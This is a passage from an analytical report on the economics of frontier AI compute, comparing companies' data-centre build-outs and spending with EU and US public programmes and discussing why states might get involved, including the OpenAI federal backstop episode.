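These runs are far smaller than frontier runs. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute and roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest active network had about a three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data centre. Training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap would close in five or six years if both rates continued.

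Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will reach the frontier. Bitcoin is the largest network of this kind, and all its mining machines together are worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Prime Intellect itself used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, its next, larger RL run. Volunteers could keep capable open models within a few years of the frontier, but they offer no cheap way to reach it.

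### What companies are building

Satellite images and planning documents show that companies are still building very large single sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About 80 per cent of such estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three sites is uncertain. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity because its chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in China has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

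The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the growth should resume. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

The size of a site sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a run there. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. OpenAI has said that the GPT-6 Astra run at Abilene used at least 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That minimum equals about 270,000 H100s, which is a little over half the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the site in May 2026 and about 15 per cent of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's largest run therefore appears to have needed a very large site, but only a small part of the company's chips.

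Anthropic's chips are more scattered. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, around 500,000 of them at New Carlisle. The rest were at other Amazon and Google sites, and in 2026 Anthropic added capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave and rented the whole of SpaceXAI's first Colossus data centre. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which run at different speeds and need different software, so they are hard to combine in one synchronised run. This matters little when each type serves its own customers or generates its own RL attempts. Anthropic could hardly have grown so fast this way if most of its work had needed one site.

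### Why companies still prefer large sites

Epoch AI gives several reasons why companies don't build many small data centres, even though so much of the work can be done anywhere. A large site can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need more communication than distant sites can handle. A company with scattered sites would be at a disadvantage if one of those methods turned out to be best. Long-distance links also add points of failure, and every additional site needs its own permits and skilled workers.

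A large site is also easy to reassign. A company can use it to pretrain a model for three months, then to produce RL attempts, then to serve customers, whereas a small site can do only the last two. This matters to a company that has promised to pay for its chips years in advance and does not know what it will need them for. A developer can also justify a gigawatt campus even if it pretrains there for only part of the year.

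Power constraints, however, favour dividing training among several sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single customer that might fail. Dividing a cluster lets a company use spare capacity at many existing power plants. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to choose single campuses while they can get enough power, and to link several when they want more than about 10 gigawatts. Microsoft already plans to connect its Fairwater sites for training.

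### What location shows about who can pay

Spreading a training run over several sites hardly changes its cost. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the data centres cost about $90 billion and the servers about $150 billion, whether they are in one place or 23. A developer that could not raise $240 billion for a single campus would find it no easier to raise the same amount for 23 smaller ones. Distributed training removes a limit on power, so it may even allow spending to grow for longer.

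Distributed training lets more companies share the cost. Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI built Anthropic's main sites and charge it rent, so Anthropic did not have to finance them. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 will cost about $58 billion when complete, nearly three times Carey's limit for one company's experiment. SpaceXAI can pay for it partly because it rents capacity to rivals. Several mid-sized states could in principle link national sites in the same way, though they would still need the chips.

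Developers can also still rent more of the existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's later total for the five, 6.1 million H100 equivalents, is 38 per cent of the world's working chips if new chips take three months to install and 51 per cent if they take six, so whether their share is below half depends on the delay. The remaining chips run recommendation systems, smaller models and other companies' products, and a frontier developer can obtain many of them by outbidding their current users.

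That room may run out within a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, they will have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's supply. To keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. A state would need chips from the same factories, so to get ahead of the companies it would have to take their chips or pay for new factories.

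## Public budgets: what states spend on AI compute, and whether cost is their reason

If only states will be able to afford the frontier, they should eventually outspend companies there. Public budgets show no sign of this so far. The main programmes in the European Union and the United States are far smaller than what one leading developer spends on compute in a year. They also depend on substantial private money, and legislators have not yet approved much of the public part.

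### Money announced and money spent

| Programme | Amount | Period | What it buys | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, first phase | up to €1 billion from the EU, matched by member states | from 2027 | computing time at sites that consortia build | EU part budgeted, no bidder chosen |
| EU gigafactories, second phase | up to €4 billion from the EU, matched by member states | from 2028 | more computing time at the same sites | depends on the next EU budget |
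| EU gigafactories, private money | at least €20 billion | both phases | buildings, chips, operation | expected, not raised |
| Genesis Mission (US), federal agencies | over $5 billion | partly fiscal 2026 and 2027 | research awards, datasets, test facilities | partly awarded |
| Genesis Mission, companies | $2.5 billion | not stated | donated computing and access to models | pledged |
| US Department of Energy supercomputers | $1.2 billion | fiscal 2027 | several AI supercomputers | requested; both chambers of Congress rejected the sum |
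| OpenAI's compute, for comparison | about $50 billion | 2026 | research and serving customers | company's commitment |

The European Commission wants up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. Its headline figure is €30 billion, but it hopes to attract two thirds of that from private investors. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU itself can give each of four smaller sites up to €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and each of three larger sites up to €200 million and €800 million. The EU's contribution would therefore total at most €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Only the first-phase money is firm, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays reporting by the news site Reporter. The rest depends on an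 EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments have yet to agree.

The winning consortia will build and run the sites, and the EU and 18 member states will buy computing time from them. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, calls this public money an "anchor customer" that makes the private investment less risky. The public share may be smaller than the Commission's figure of 34 per cent, which Fakti.bg reports applies only to the AI chips, and not to buildings, networks, staff or electricity. If chips account for five eighths of a site's cost, as servers do in Epoch AI's example of a 10-gigawatt training run, public money would cover about 21 per cent of the cost of building it.

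*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) puts each site at 100,000 advanced chips or more, about four times as many as the largest EU site has today. Under the requirements ITPro reports, only the larger sites must reach four times today's level, and the smaller ones must reach three times. The seven sites would then hold about 600,000 chips in total. If these were Nvidia GB200s, the type OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, they would equal about 1.6 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The EU would reach that total only after the second phase.

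EuroHPC JU has postponed its deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. According to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the February date gives member states time to complete their national budget procedures. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts. She expected the projects to start within a year.

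Companies have doubts about the demand as well as the money. Industry experts told Reporter that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The tender for Europe's largest public programme requires an equal split of capacity between training and running models, but the experts put current demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running them.

The American programme is broader but buys less compute. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI for scientific research, by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes research awards, datasets and facilities contributed by more than 15 agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports more than $1.5 billion from the Defense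 Department over two fiscal years, most of it in the second, and more than $400 million from the National Science Foundation for 20 test facilities. Awards so far have been much smaller. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports $159 million for a second phase of projects in October.

The administration's $1.2 billion request was for frontier-style hardware, in the form of several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 32 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the capacity of OpenAI's site at Abilene. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and a Senate draft allows about $468 million for all Genesis work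 at the Energy Department. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, said it was "limited by funding". The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's yearly budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, as Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. That cut would be nearly as large as the entire federal commitment to Genesis.

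The Genesis commitments would cover about five weeks of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. At $1.15 to the euro, the EU's first-phase public money, including member states' matching half, would cover less than three weeks, and the entire €30 billion would cover about eight months. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* puts the package at about a twentieth of what large US technology companies plan to spend on data centres this year. The gap in annual spending is even larger, because the European money will take several years to spend.

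Public money in China and the Gulf is harder to compare, because much of it passes through investment funds and state-owned companies. MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, was one of the original backers of OpenAI's Stargate project, so a project that counts as private in the United States includes a foreign state's money on commercial terms. China's total AI hardware gives a rough upper limit on its public compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative put China's share of the world's AI compute at 15 per cent at the end of 2025. If that is right, all its companies and public bodies together had the equivalent of 1.8 to 2.4 million H100s, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI alone.

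### What a national project could buy

These budgets are much smaller than governments could make them. The US government can raise more through taxes and borrowing than any company can, and the argument that only states will afford the frontier is strongest when it rests on that capacity. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated what an American national project could do with it. They put the Manhattan Project's peak yearly cost at 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and NASA's during the Apollo programme at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion.

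They then asked how large a training run three years of spending at the Apollo level would buy:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The sum in brackets covers three yearly purchases, with each year's chips delivering 30 per cent more computation per dollar than the last. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. The final factor of 2 accounts for the higher speed of chips at 8-bit precision.

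As a check, Berg and Ho projected how many AI chips the United States would have if Nvidia's sales kept growing, and assumed the project would use nearly all of them. They got the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although at the utilisation and precision in the formula those chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹. Their overall estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. That estimate is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and about 140 times the total for a 100-day run on 100,000 GB200 chips.

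The two methods agree because Berg and Ho project that American buyers will spend an average of about $230 billion a year, close to the Apollo figure. This weakens the affordability argument, since a government spending Apollo's share of GDP would buy about as many chips as companies were already going to buy. Much of the project's advantage would come from using them all on a single model. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling the country's AI compute would make the largest run four to five times bigger even if the total did not grow, which is worth about a year of progress. Private spending has since passed the Apollo level. The biggest US technology companies will spend $670 billion on compute clusters this year, nearly three times the Apollo figure of $244 billion.

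A government has a much larger advantage over a single developer. The Apollo figure is about five times OpenAI's compute spending for 2026. But if the cost of staying at the frontier grows between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, as estimates for the largest training runs suggest, a budget five times larger lasts only 1.3 to 1.8 years longer. If Congress gave AI 3 per cent of GDP, roughly what the country spends on defence, the government would have about $900 billion a year. That is 18 times OpenAI's spending and would last 2.3 to 3.3 years longer. These figures assume that OpenAI's budget stops growing at $50 billion, so they overstate how much longer the government could keep up. Carey's 2018 estimate gave a similarly short gap.

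Berg and Ho assumed the money and political support would be there, and did not predict that such a project would happen. They listed several reasons it might fall short. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and a buyer of this size would drive up their price. Engineers also need trial runs at intermediate sizes before a very large one, and those take time regardless of funding. A single site for the run would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity Microsoft plans for its Wisconsin campus in 2028. The estimate also counted three years of spending, and the US government has not begun any project of this size, so the end of 2027 is no longer a realistic date.

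### Reasons other than cost

Governments and advocates of state involvement mostly do not argue that companies will run out of money. In Europe, the usual reason for state involvement is to reduce dependence on other countries. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saying that a European AI is "essential for our future independence". The gigafactories would provide limited independence, since the Commission has signed letters of intent for their hardware with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

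Cost is part of the reason in Europe. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion, and EuroHPC JU says that public purchases will help to unlock private investment. If European investors were willing to build the sites without help, the EU would have less need to promise those purchases. But at $38 billion per gigawatt, €4–5 billion buys a site of only about 120 to 150 megawatts, and companies in the United States have built sites several times larger because they expected enough customers. The problem in Europe is uncertain demand rather than a frontier too expensive for any private firm.

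Washington's main reason for spending on AI compute is rivalry with China. Liu reports that Gil presented Genesis in those terms at a public event in April, and pointed to a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing. The programme also has military aims. Its list of challenges now includes designing weapons components faster, and the Pentagon is particularly interested in quantum technology and digital models of physical systems.

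Supporters of a much larger state project also cite security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that private laboratories may be close to building systems that would give whoever controls them an unmatched strategic advantage, and that China has almost certainly penetrated all of these laboratories. Its case for government involvement begins with spying and sabotage. Aschenbrenner makes a similar case in *Situational Awareness*, and a government could act on it even while companies were profitable.

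Fear of dangerous capabilities is another reason for states to get involved, and it would probably grow if frontier models became much cheaper. If a model able to help design weapons cost $1 million to train instead of $1 billion, many more groups could build one, and governments would have more reason to intervene. Under the affordability argument, by contrast, states step in only as models become more expensive. Someone can therefore expect governments to take a larger part in AI without relying on the claim about cost.

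Official statements are imperfect evidence of motives. Gil and his colleagues were asking Congress for money, and arguments about rivalry with China appeal to both parties. But Congress has not yet agreed to pay even for the supercomputers in the 2027 request. Rivalry may bring much larger budgets, particularly after a crisis, but neither cost nor security has so far led the EU or the United States to spend as much as the leading companies.

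### OpenAI and the federal backstop

Companies could also involve the state by asking it to take on some of their risk. In a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts for the electricity grid (Lehane 2025). He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, to counter China's position in materials such as copper and rare earths.

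About a week later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, went further at a *Wall Street Journal* event. According to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*, she hoped that banks, private equity and perhaps government would help finance the company's data centres, and said that a public backstop or guarantee "allows the financing to happen". She said a guarantee lowers the interest rate and raises the share of a project that lenders will finance. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion. If lenders will provide 60 per cent, the owners must find $15.2 billion themselves. If a guarantee persuades lenders to provide 90 per cent, the owners need only $3.8 billion, so $15.2 billion would support four data centres. If the tenants stopped paying, taxpayers would bear much of the loss.

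Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". David Sacks, the administration's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg the next day that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Sam Altman replied on 6 November that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, against commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

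OpenAI kept asking for the tax credit. Altman called it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" (Business Day, 2025) and said that rebuilding American industry would help every company in the sector. The two do differ, because a credit costs the government a known share of each investment, while a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails. PYMNTS gives the credit's existing rate as 35 per cent. Lehane's letter mentions more than $400 billion of Stargate investment over three years. If all of it qualified, the credit would cost about $140 billion, or $47 billion a year. That is far more than any public AI compute programme in Europe or the United States, and the money would go to private owners.

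Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the administration to ask whether it planned to support OpenAI (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected that the company was tying itself so closely to the government and the wider economy that the government would eventually have to rescue it. She also wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants that could support its data centres. In his letter, Lehane had asked for those on behalf of manufacturers, and only the tax credit would have gone directly to data centres. Friar's words are better evidence for Warren's worry, although Friar had withdrawn them.

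The episode does not show that OpenAI had run out of private finance, since any borrower would welcome a cheaper loan. After the administration refused a backstop, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from investors a year later. Sacks based his refusal, however, on there being several frontier developers. If the high fixed costs of research left only one or two, a government that wanted a frontier model for military or security reasons would find it much harder to let one fail.
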